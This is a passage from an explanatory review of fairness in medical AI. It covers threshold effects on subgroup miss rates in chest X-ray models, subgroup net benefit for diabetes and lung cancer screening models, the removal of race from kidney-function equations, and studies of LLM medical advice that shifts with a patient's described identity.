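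Scores can be lower in one group for a legitimate reason. Suppose 20% of older patients and 5% of younger patients have a certain lung disease, and X-rays are equally informative in both groups. The table shows how likely each X-ray appearance is in ill and healthy people, and the resulting chance of illness.

| X-ray shows | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Chance of illness if older | Chance of illness if younger |
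|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear shadow | 50% | 2% | 86% | 57% |
| Faint shadow | 30% | 18% | 29% | 8% |
| No shadow | 20% | 80% | 6% | 1% |

A perfectly calibrated model with a threshold of 20% would flag older patients with either kind of shadow, but younger patients only with a clear one. It would miss 20% of ill older patients and 50% of ill younger ones. It would also wrongly flag 20% of healthy older patients and 2% of healthy younger ones. The AUC is 0.84 in both groups, so the model distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones equally well in each.

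The clinic could equalise the miss rates by lowering the threshold to 5% for younger patients. Out of 1,000 younger patients, this would catch 15 more of the 50 who are ill and produce 171 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra case. But a 20% threshold implies that the clinic should accept at most four false alarms per true case, so closing the gap would make the product worse by the clinic's own standard. If the clinic thinks a miss rate of 50% is intolerable, it has probably undervalued missed disease in everyone and should lower the threshold for older patients as well.

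That argument requires the base rates to be right. They often are for age, because many lung and heart diseases are rarer in young people. For race, a low recorded rate may mean that doctors missed cases, and a model trained on those records would miss similar ones. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* argues that equal miss rates are desirable even when a disease is truly less common in one group, because the patients the model misses are disadvantaged either way. The paper also acknowledges that when base rates differ, no imperfect model can have equal miss rates, false-positive rates and precision across groups all at once.

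The MIT results show this conflict in practice. Among models that recognise normal X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race). These models also had lower average precision. The researchers warn that enforcing equal error rates can lead to levelling down, in which a model gets worse for the better-served group without improving for the other.

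Comparing AUCs between groups helps to separate the two explanations, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold. CheXzero's three AUCs above 0.9 are for all patients together, so they can't show which explanation is right. Bissoto and colleagues report AUCs by race for another model, which they trained to detect an enlarged heart and tested on 22,281 Stanford images. Its AUC was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients. But at one shared threshold, it caught 60% of cases in Black patients and 43% in White patients, with false-positive rates of 11% and 6%. Nearly all of this racial gap comes from the threshold. This model missed disease more often in White patients, the opposite of CheXzero, so the direction of the gap in one model doesn't reliably predict its direction in another.

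In the same test, the model did seem to detect disease less well in older patients. It missed more cases and raised more false alarms in people over 60 than in younger people, and its AUC was 0.83 for the older group and 0.88 for the younger. The direction of the X-rays made a similar difference. The AUC was 0.90 when they passed through the chest from back to front and 0.85 when they passed from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. Hospitals mostly use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand, so any group that arrives sicker will tend to get less reliable readings.

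Children are the clearest case of weaker detection. Xu and colleagues tested eight models, all trained only on adult X-rays, on pneumonia in patients from Nanjing. CheXzero's AUC fell from 0.79 in adults to 0.53 in children, little better than chance. Any threshold low enough to detect most of the sick children would also flag most of the healthy ones. The AUC of the best model, MAVL, fell from 0.95 to 0.81, which suggests that children's X-rays contain usable information that CheXzero did not extract.

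A model may perform poorly on groups of patients that don't match any standard category. Bissoto and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the Stanford images into 15 groups by similarity, without giving it any information about the patients. Sensitivity across these groups ranged from 10% to 98%, and AUC from 0.67 to 0.89, much wider ranges than for groups defined by sex, age or race. One group, with a sensitivity of 10%, consisted largely of men with a high body-mass index.

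Part of that spread is an artefact, because the clustering program also used the model's own scores. The group with the lowest AUC consisted mostly of images that the model had classified as positive, so its sensitivity was bound to be near 100% and its false-positive rate nearly as high. Such a group will usually have a low AUC too, because its images all have similar scores. This was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. The method is useful for finding images that a specialist should look at again, but it doesn't show that the model misses disease in a dozen hidden kinds of patient.

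In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how much changing a model's thresholds can reduce missed findings. They trained models to detect many findings at once and focused on the rare ones. For one model, they kept the scores unchanged but lowered the thresholds for flagging a finding. They chose the new thresholds to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-served group while aiming to keep at least 5% of flags correct. In the Hanoi data, the average miss rate for rare findings fell from 47% to 27%, but the number of flags rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 images, or about 580 flags in a test set with 56 true cases. A stricter rule, which aimed for 10% of flags to be correct, roughly halved the number of flags and still lowered the miss rate to 31%.

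With so few cases, the Hanoi figures are rough. The Boston test set had 78,946 images and 2,889 rare findings, and the lower thresholds helped less there. The average miss rate fell from 86.6% to 74.1%, while flags tripled from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100 images. The miss rate for whichever racial group fared worst fell from 94.5% to 88.0%. The change found more disease in every group Pham and colleagues tracked, but the worst-off group gained about half as much as the average, so the change looks harmful if judged only by the gap between them. Whether it made the model a better product depends on whether radiologists could handle three times as many flags, most of them false.

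These results suggest that a shared threshold accounts for a good part of CheXzero's gaps in missed disease, though nobody has measured how much. The threshold probably matters most for age, because base rates differ widely between age groups. It also affects the comparison with radiologists, who each trade off misses against false alarms differently. A threshold that flagged nearly everyone would have shrunk the model's gaps without making it any better at reading X-rays.

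### Products on sale

The models discussed so far are research models, but hospitals buy commercial ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025, according to Bissoto and colleagues. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require tests at outside hospitals. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) looked for published evidence on how radiology products perform in different groups. They found 545 studies that tested 252 products. Only 77 studies reported both the number of patients in each group and the product's performance for that group, and only eight did so by race or ethnicity. About 30% of studies of chest X-ray products gave some results by group, a higher share than for most other products. More recent studies were not significantly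 more likely to include these results, and manufacturer-funded studies were no better or worse than others.

Without results by group, a buyer can at least calculate how bad things could be. Walston and colleagues use this formula:

lowest possible subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup share

They apply the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product whose reported sensitivities averaged 84% across 27 studies. Women made up 47% of patients on average. At 84% sensitivity, the product misses 16 of every 100 ill patients. If 47 of those 100 are women and all 16 missed patients are women, it catches 31 of the 47 women, or 66%. The formula gives the same answer: 1 − 0.16/0.47 = 0.66.

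The calculation gives a lower bound, not an estimate, because it assumes that the product misses no men. The same 84% would also result if the product caught every ill woman and 70% of ill men. In the invented clinic with groups A and B, overall sensitivity was 82% and group B had 20% of the ill patients, so the formula gives a minimum sensitivity of 10% for group B, compared with a true figure of 50%.

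The subgroup share should be its share of ill patients, because only they count towards sensitivity. Walston and colleagues used women's share of all patients, which is correct only if the disease is equally common in both sexes. If women were 35% of the ill, their minimum sensitivity would drop to 54%. The 84% is also an average over studies with different patients and findings, so the 66% minimum does not describe any particular hospital. The minimum falls as the group gets smaller. Asian patients made up about 14% of a typical dataset, and a model could miss every case in a group that size and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%.

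Publishing results by group would help only if the groups were large enough. Walston and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 139 infected men and 139 infected women to measure sensitivity for tuberculosis reasonably well in each sex. If one patient in ten has the disease, the study needs about 2,800 patients in total, but one study with that prevalence had 1,232. Of 21 tuberculosis datasets, 14 were probably too small to compare the sexes, let alone smaller groups.

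Official product documents are no more informative, at least in Japan, where medical software must come with a package insert covering its safety, effectiveness and proper use. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the inserts for all 20 AI radiology products approved there by the end of 2024. None reported accuracy by sex, age or race, and 16 gave only the number of test patients, with no other information about them. Three reported results by make of scanner, so manufacturers can break down their results when they consider a difference relevant.

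Sensitivity by group would not be enough on its own, as the insert for one breast ultrasound product shows. The product, which marks possible lesions, caught every case in its test of 230 patients, so it cannot have missed more disease in one group than in another in that test. But 97.8% of healthy patients had at least one false mark. Doctors who use it still have to decide which marks are real, and Kikuchi and colleagues found no insert that broke down doctors' results with AI help by the patient's sex or age. To know how such a product will work for its own patients, a hospital has to test it on them, with its own doctors and enough cases from each group to tell a real gap from chance.

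## Equal error rates or equal benefit: screening models for diabetes and lung cancer

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients and finds a real gap between groups has to decide whether closing it would help anyone. Sensitivity and false-positive rates aren't enough to decide this, because they measure how often errors occur without accounting for the harm each one does. Net benefit accounts for that harm, and hospitals can calculate it for each group.

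### Counting benefit instead of errors

Net benefit is the number of true cases caught minus a discounted number of false alarms, per person screened:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of ill people the model flags, FP the number of healthy people it flags, n the number screened, and t the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for each true case, so each false alarm counts as a ninth of a case.

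Suppose t is 10% in the invented clinic with groups A and B. The net benefit is 72/800 − (36/800)/9, or 0.085, for group A and 10/200 − (9/200)/9, or 0.045, for group B. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and so does treating everybody, because one person in ten is ill and nine false alarms cancel out one true case. Both groups are therefore better off with the model, although B gains only about half as much per person.

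If a regulator demands equal sensitivity and the developer can't raise it for group B, the developer can comply by making the model miss 32 of the 72 cases it was catching in group A.

| | Net benefit in A | Net benefit in B | Ill people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Use the model as built | 0.085 | 0.045 | 82 |
| Cut A's sensitivity to 50% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 50 |

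After the cut, the groups have equal sensitivity, false-positive rates, precision and net benefit. But nobody in group B is better off, and the model fails to flag 32 more ill people in group A. The chest X-ray researchers warned about this kind of levelling down.

Ordinary net benefit has a weakness when used to compare groups. Treating nobody scores zero in every group, even if one group has three times as much disease as another and so loses more from the lack of treatment. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, which the journal Epidemiology published in December 2025, correct for this by adding each group's starting point:

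subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

The term λ is the share of the illness's harm that treatment prevents, from 0 for a useless treatment to 1 for a complete cure. A group scores 1 if nobody falls ill and 0 if everybody falls ill and goes untreated. The difference between two groups' scores therefore includes any inequality that existed before the model.

### A diabetes model that helped the worst-off group most

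The first test case was a model that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors can refer those people to a diet and exercise programme. The data came from 477,558 volunteers aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a British health study. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues set t at 15%, following how an existing diabetes score is used, and λ at 0.58, because one prevention programme had reduced new cases by 58%. The table gives scores per 10,000 people for the version of the model that used ethnicity as an input. One point is worth as much as sparing one person in 10,000 from diabetes.

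| Group | People | Developed diabetes | Score without a model | Score with the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 10,303 | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 7,476 | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 8,363 | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 450,214 | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

The model helped every group and reduced the 421-point gap between White and Asian volunteers by 48 points (95% interval 32 to 66). Asian volunteers gained nearly eight times as much as White volunteers, largely because more of them would go on to develop diabetes. Requiring every group to gain equally would therefore have made this product worse and hurt the people with the most disease.

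Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tried sending a random 5% of people to the programme, which treats all groups alike. This also narrowed the gap, by 25 points according to the paper, although its formula gives about 14 if the programme works as well as assumed. Both groups were worse off, since most of those chosen would never have developed diabetes, but white volunteers lost more because fewer of them stood to benefit. Judging the policy only by the size of the gap would therefore make it look like an improvement.

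The results for the smaller groups are less certain. Only 320 Black volunteers developed diabetes, and all versions of the model predicted risks that were too extreme in the three minority groups. The researchers tested the models on the same volunteers they had trained them on. They corrected statistically for the overestimate of performance this causes, but the gains might still be smaller elsewhere. They also assumed that the programme works equally well for everyone referred to it.

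### Lung cancer scans and limited capacity

The second model predicted who would develop lung cancer within six years, so that people at high risk could be selected for scans. The 480,488 volunteers were divided into fifths by the deprivation of the area they lived in. About 0.7% of the most deprived fifth developed lung cancer, compared with 0.2% of the least deprived. The risk threshold for screening was 1.5%, as in British and American programmes, and λ, the estimated reduction in lung cancer deaths from screening, was 0.20.

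Again, the model helped every group. The most deprived fifth gained 5.0 points per 10,000 and the next fifth 2.1, which reduced the gap between the most and least deprived from 42 points to 38. The gains were small, but they went mainly to the people at highest risk.

At the 1.5% threshold, the model selected just under 5% of people for a scan. If there are enough scanners, each group can have the threshold that suits it best, because scanning one person does not prevent another from being scanned. Fairness and quality conflict only when scans run short. To study this conflict, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues capped scans at 3% of the population, then at 1%, and varied the thresholds separately for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. They kept the combinations in which neither the population as a whole nor the most deprived fifth could do better without the other doing worse.

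With a 3% cap, the gains from the remaining options differed by up to 4.2 points for the most deprived fifth and by up to 0.8 points for the whole population. The researchers call the overall differences very small. But even with no cap, screening gained only about 2 points per 10,000 across the whole population, so 0.8 is a large part of what the programme can achieve. A health service may have good reasons to give the most deprived fifth priority, but doing so would meaningfully reduce the benefit to other people. The researchers note that it could instead pay for more scans.

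### Why fairness methods level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods, because of how they define the task, miss cancers in one group to match another, which few developers would do deliberately. Sensitivity of 90% in both groups meets a requirement of equal sensitivity, but so does 50% in both. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy least. The model therefore turns borderline negatives into positives in the group with low sensitivity, and borderline positives into negatives in the other group.

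Their example is an imaginary lung cancer model that misses more cases in Black patients than in White ones. Flagging more borderline Black patients finds more cancers but requires extra scans. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap may remain. The only way left to close it is to stop flagging some White patients, which leaves their cancers undiagnosed and does not help Black patients.

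Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The methods made the groups' results nearly equal partly by raising the worse-off group's results and partly by lowering the better-off group's. The datasets concerned income and credit, so the examples show how levelling down happens but not how often it happens in medicine. The examples also revealed a reporting problem, because developers usually publish the difference between groups instead of each group's result. Readers then can't tell whether a gap closed because the worse-off group's results improved or because the better-off group's declined.

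The objection applies only where making one group worse off does not help the other. It would not apply to correcting the hospital risk score, because places in the care-management programmes were limited. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking an advantage away can be justified when the good is scarce. They also consider levelling down as a protest, in which a developer could withhold good performance from everyone until the model works for all groups. This would put commercial pressure on buyers because the better-served group is often the largest market. In cancer screening, though, such a protest would harm patients with undiagnosed tumours. Refusing to sell or buy the product would make the same protest without hiding information from doctors.

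They propose setting a minimum for every group, such as a sensitivity of at least 80%, and letting no group fall in order to match another. This avoids levelling down, but it can still do harm if the model has little information about a group. In group B of the invented clinic, an 80% minimum means catching 16 of the 20 ill people. If the missed cases lie just below the threshold, the developer can reach the minimum with no extra false alarms, and B's net benefit rises from 0.045 to 0.075. If the missed cases have the lowest scores in the group, the model has to flag all 180 healthy people first, and B's net benefit falls to −0.02, which is worse than using no model, even though sensitivity has risen.

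### Penalising unfairness during training

Developers can also try to remove gaps between groups while they train a model, as the chest X-ray researchers did. A fairness penalty makes training minimise the difference between groups' scores as well as prediction errors, and the developer decides how heavily to weight the penalty.

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) was the broadest early test of such penalties in medicine. It used records from Stanford's hospitals, a national insurance database and an intensive care unit in Boston to predict outcomes such as death, long stays and readmission. It tested six penalties, at ten strengths each, across 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient trait. The penalties usually reduced the difference they targeted, but nearly always made predictions worse within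 the groups. For example, penalising differences between age groups in a model of readmission almost eliminated the gap in scores but substantially lowered the AUC for every age group.

Stanford's readmission model was an exception. Its AUC was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.71 for White patients. A penalty that pushed all racial groups towards the same distribution of scores raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69. The increase may be due to chance, because the test set probably contained only about 45 Black patients who were readmitted. The researchers also warned that their type of penalty might exaggerate the trade-off, compared with methods that impose equality as a strict constraint.

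A lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean worse care, so a later study measured net benefit directly. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained models on insurance records from 5.8 million Americans to predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Doctors use such predictions to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. The team compared ordinary training to training a separate model for each group, penalizing unequal performance or error rates, and focusing on the worst-served group. They evaluated the models at the 7.5% and 20% risk thresholds in US guidelines.

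After the researchers adjusted thresholds for any calibration errors, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on all groups together. Strong penalties for unequal error rates made those rates similar, but pushed everyone's predicted risk towards the average, so the models underestimated risk for high-risk patients and overestimated it for low-risk patients. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit but brought back the unequal error rates. Weak penalties sometimes helped slightly because they improved calibration, which a developer can do directly.

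These results are good evidence against using training penalties as a routine repair, but they have limits. About 82% of the patients lacked complete ten-year follow-up, so the results depend on statistical weights that compensate for the missing years. The study also assumed that records measure disease equally well in every group and that anyone above the threshold can get treatment. Neither assumption held for the hospital risk score. In such cases, Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking calibration against a better measure of the outcome, as the audit did.

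### When everyone gains and the gap widens

Avoiding levelling down is not enough to make a product fair. In the invented clinic, 10% of each group is ill, so both start with a subgroup net benefit of 0.90. If treatment is a complete cure, the model raises group A to 0.985 and group B to 0.945. Both groups are healthier than before, but the model has created an inequality between them.

Members of group B can reasonably object to this, especially if group A's 90% sensitivity shows that the disease is detectable. Raising B's sensitivity to 90% would answer their objection, since the model would then catch 18 of B's 20 cases instead of 10. Cutting A's sensitivity would not help them. The improvement might take more training data from group B, more reliable diagnoses in its records, or a test that works better on its members. Such a gap is a reason to expect more from the developer, and a regulator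 who accepts levelling down removes the incentive to make these improvements.

A model can also narrow the gap while performing worse for the disadvantaged group than an available alternative. The diabetes model that ignored ethnicity gave Asian volunteers about 23 points, which still reduced their disadvantage compared with White volunteers, but the better model would have given them 55. Comparing a product only with no product, or one group only with another, can hide this kind of failure. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend that developers routinely report subgroup net benefit, and it is most informative when they report it for the alternatives too.

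### Ethnicity, age and sex as inputs

Leaving ethnicity out of the diabetes model made it worse for Asian volunteers because the model then underestimated their risk. It gave an Asian person the same score as anyone else of the same weight, age and blood pressure, although the Asian person was more likely to develop diabetes. Including ethnicity corrected this, and the advantage of 32 points for Asian volunteers (95% interval 16 to 49) is unlikely to be due to chance. Training a separate model for each ethnic group brought no further improvement. Adding the deprivation score to the lung cancer model made no meaningful difference, presumably because smoking history and other inputs already provided most of the same information.

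Medical images raise the same issue. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, built a system that slightly adjusts an image model's internal numbers according to the patient's age, sex and similar traits. On a public set of skin-lesion images, it improved sensitivity by 4.1% over the best competing method, with larger gains for under-represented patients. They argue that hiding such traits from a model can remove information a doctor would use. Skin type, for example, changes how a lesion looks.

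That seems to contradict the chest X-ray research, in which models that encoded more about patients' age, sex and race tended to have more unequal errors. Both findings can hold if the effect of using a trait depends on why it predicts disease. A trait helps when it adds information about illness that the other inputs lack and that will still hold for new patients, but it harms when it reflects how one hospital happened to collect its data. Developers often can't tell which is the case without testing the model elsewhere.

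Critics also object to using race even where it improves predictions. They worry that it encourages doctors to treat a social category as a biological one, and that it builds past inequalities, such as missed diagnoses, into future care. These objections are weaker for the diabetes model, where including ethnicity directed more preventive care to people who needed it. They were much stronger in the best-known dispute over race as an input, which concerned a formula for kidney function.

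### Removing race from the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A high level suggests weak kidneys. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* explains that earlier equations also included race because Black participants in previous studies had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The standard 2009 equation therefore raised the estimate for every Black patient by about 16%.

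In July 2020, two US kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider this. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force judged the alternatives on six criteria, including performance against measured kidney function, consequences for care and how patient-centred each option was. In 2021 the task force recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new equation, refitted without race. It relied mainly on a study led by Lesley Inker, which compared equations in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose kidney function had been measured directly. The table shows the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

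| Equation | Black patients | Non-Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race adjustment left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

On these figures, the new equation was about as inaccurate for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and it was less accurate for everyone else. Whether it was fairer depends on how one measures the gap. The two groups' errors became nearly equal in size, at 3.6 and 3.9, but the difference between the errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5 because one group's estimates were now too low and the other's too high.

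The best argument for the change is that an error that delays care may harm Black patients more than an equally large error that leads to earlier care. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease and delay referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* that Black Americans are more likely than White patients to progress to kidney failure and less likely to join a transplant list before they need dialysis. The old adjustment was also crude, since it gave the same increase to every patient a clinic recorded as Black, whatever their ancestry, diet or build.

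But non-Black patients, the large majority, now get estimates that make their kidneys look healthier than they are, so some will learn of their disease later. Estimates that are too low can also harm Black patients, for instance by ruling out a healthy would-be kidney donor or leading a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug. *CYSTATIN C* reports that Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, without separate values for Black patients. This equation is accurate for most Europeans, but if the American figures also apply in Europe, it gives Black Europeans the largest error in the table.

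A different blood test may avoid most of this conflict. It measures cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter and whose level does not depend on race in the way creatinine's does. Yan and colleagues pooled studies that compared estimated with measured kidney function. Estimates from equations using cystatin C alone were on average 0.5 too high for Black participants and 0.1 too low for others, both small enough to be chance. For creatinine equations, individual results for Black participants ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low. The average was only 2.1 too low, but it understates the errors because it combines equations with and without race, whose errors partly cancel out.

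*GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that the race-free equations combining the two blood tests were more accurate and had smaller differences between Black and non-Black participants. Removing race from the creatinine equation shifted error from one group towards the other, whereas adding a better measurement reduced it for both. The practical obstacle is that laboratories, which already run creatinine tests routinely, would have to add the second test.

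## Language models whose medical advice changes with the patient's described identity

The developers of the diabetes model and the kidney equations could choose whether to use ethnicity or race as an input. LLM developers have less control, because the input is whatever a doctor or patient writes, and medical notes often mention a patient's sex, race, job or housing. Researchers have tested whether these details change the advice LLMs give.

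### Changing only the description of the patient

The standard experiment starts with a vignette about a patient, such as a 40-year-old with chest pain, a fast pulse and a normal blood test. Researchers make copies that differ only in how they describe the patient, for example as Black, homeless or wealthy. They ask a model the same questions about each copy, such as how urgent the case is and whether the patient needs a scan, and compare the answers. Education researchers use the same method to test feedback on student essays.

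The experiment can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If income has no bearing on whether someone needs a CT scan, and a model recommends one for a rich patient but not for an otherwise identical poor one, at least one of the two answers is wrong. So if a new label changes the answer in 20% of pairs, at least 10% of all the answers are wrong. But the experiment can't detect bad advice that is the same for everyone, and a test of the consumer product ChatGPT Health found something close to this.

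When a patient's described identity is medically relevant to the question, a model that changes its answer is not necessarily wrong. Abdominal pain raises the possibility of pregnancy in a young woman but not in a young man. A homeless patient may need a different plan for leaving hospital, although homelessness is no reason to change the diagnosis. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, studied triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. They assumed that sex and race should not affect the result because the US triage guidelines have no separate rules for them, but acknowledged that sex in particular can sometimes justify a different decision.

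### Urgency, scans and mental-health referrals

Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further testing for patients with low incomes. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care or for a mental-health assessment. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times more often "than clinically indicated".

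More care isn't always better care, so these results don't show that one group always got worse advice. A wealthy patient may get a needless scan, and a transgender patient with a broken wrist may get a needless psychiatric referral. These errors differ, but in both cases the model fails to answer the medical question.

Newer models have not reliably fixed the problem. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency vignettes that doctors had checked, running each one with 32 different identity labels and once with none. GPT-5 showed no improvement over the older GPT-4o and did worse on several measures. It assigned higher urgency but less advanced testing to several marginalised groups. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases, compared with 41% to 73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. Recommending screening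 for every patient with these labels is biased, and it is also useless to them because it doesn't identify which of them need it.

The same researchers also found a fault unrelated to identity. When they inserted one invented medical detail into a case, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A warning in the prompt reduced this to about 8%.

The direction of a bias can change from one medical problem to another. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, tested ten models on 100 cases of digestive complaints. The odds of a mental-health referral were 49% higher for patients described as low-income, and 63% higher for those described as Black and homeless, than for the same patients with no described identity. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in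 LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 12 models on 100 cases of dizziness and found that the mental-health referral rate was 7.7 percentage points lower for homeless patients. The models also recommended brain scans slightly more often for low-income patients, whereas the models in the 2025 emergency study had recommended scans more often for high-income patients.

The cases and models differed, so it isn't clear what caused these reversals. But a developer who made a model less likely to refer homeless patients to mental-health care, to correct the excess referrals in gastroenterology cases, could worsen the shortfall in dizziness cases.

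### Sex and a two-week headache

Sex is the hardest label to judge because it is often medically relevant. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of a constant two-week headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, changing only the patient's age and sex. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Each model received each version 30 times, for 630 trials in total. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency room.

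| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The models often diagnosed young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure in the skull with no known cause. This is a reasonable guess, since the condition is five to nine times more common in women and mostly affects those of childbearing age. For men, the models were more likely to suggest a tumour or other mass. Wong argues that sex may properly affect the diagnosis but should not affect the urgency, because the condition can cause permanent blindness if treated late. On this view, the models were wrong to let the difference in base rates affect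 how urgent they considered the case.

The evidence that the diagnosis caused the lower urgency is mixed, although the argument is persuasive. Claude mentioned a mass in 97% of its answers for 25-year-old men and recommended the emergency room equally often. Gemini mentioned a mass in 87% of its answers for 25-year-old women but never recommended the emergency room. For 38-year-old women, Claude gave the diagnosis linked to lower urgency in 87% of its answers but recommended the emergency room in 100%.

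Wong also did not have clinicians judge which answer was right, and the models could choose only between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Many of the answers that sent women to a doctor called for urgent or prompt assessment. If the emergency room is the right choice, Gemini also gave most of the young men the wrong advice, so the product would still be poor if it advised women the same way. All 630 trials used the same symptoms, so they show a large difference for this headache but not how common such differences are.

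In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 50 clinician-written cases from 44 specialties in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Each model listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. Depending on the model, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases. But the researchers didn't report how much a model's lists would differ if it were given the same version twice. The male and female lists became less alike when the researchers raised the models' randomness setting, so chance probably explains some of the difference.

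### Identity or chance

LLMs often give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which repeating a prompt changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of clinical decisions, depending on the model. If a model changes 10% of its answers when the prompt is repeated, and also 10% when the patient's race is changed, there is no evidence that race affects its advice. The changes are still evidence of a poor product, because patients with identical symptoms get different advice by chance.

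In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence stating the patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and found that six models changed 20.3% of their answers. Some of these changes were probably due to chance rather than the patient's described identity. Others may have come from the wording of the added sentence, which described a 45-year-old whenever the question didn't open with an age, including in at least one question about a newborn. The most accurate of the six models, MedGemma 27B, also changed its answers least often, at 16.0%.

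In a November 2026 audit, Young and Matthews compared the effect of changing a patient's race and sex with the variation from repeating the same prompt. They tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 50 pain cases written by a clinician and six of their own. None of the 1,386 comparisons between a patient group and White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests, even though human doctors' tendency to undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients gave good reason to expect a bias. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than repeating the prompt, by half a percentage point in the median comparison. Six differences passed a weaker correction within a single model, and all involved higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

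This audit included Beam, an openly available model that Reflection AI released in October 2026. Beam rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's on a ten-point scale, a difference too small to matter clinically. The commercial models in the audit were small and at least a year old. No comparable test of the leading commercial models from the second half of 2026 seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether they share the older models' faults or Beam's good result.

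The pain audit's result is strongest for severity ratings, where it ruled out average differences of more than about a quarter of a point on the 50 clinician-written cases. The result is weaker for opioids, partly because many models offered them to nearly every patient, which left little room for a difference to appear.

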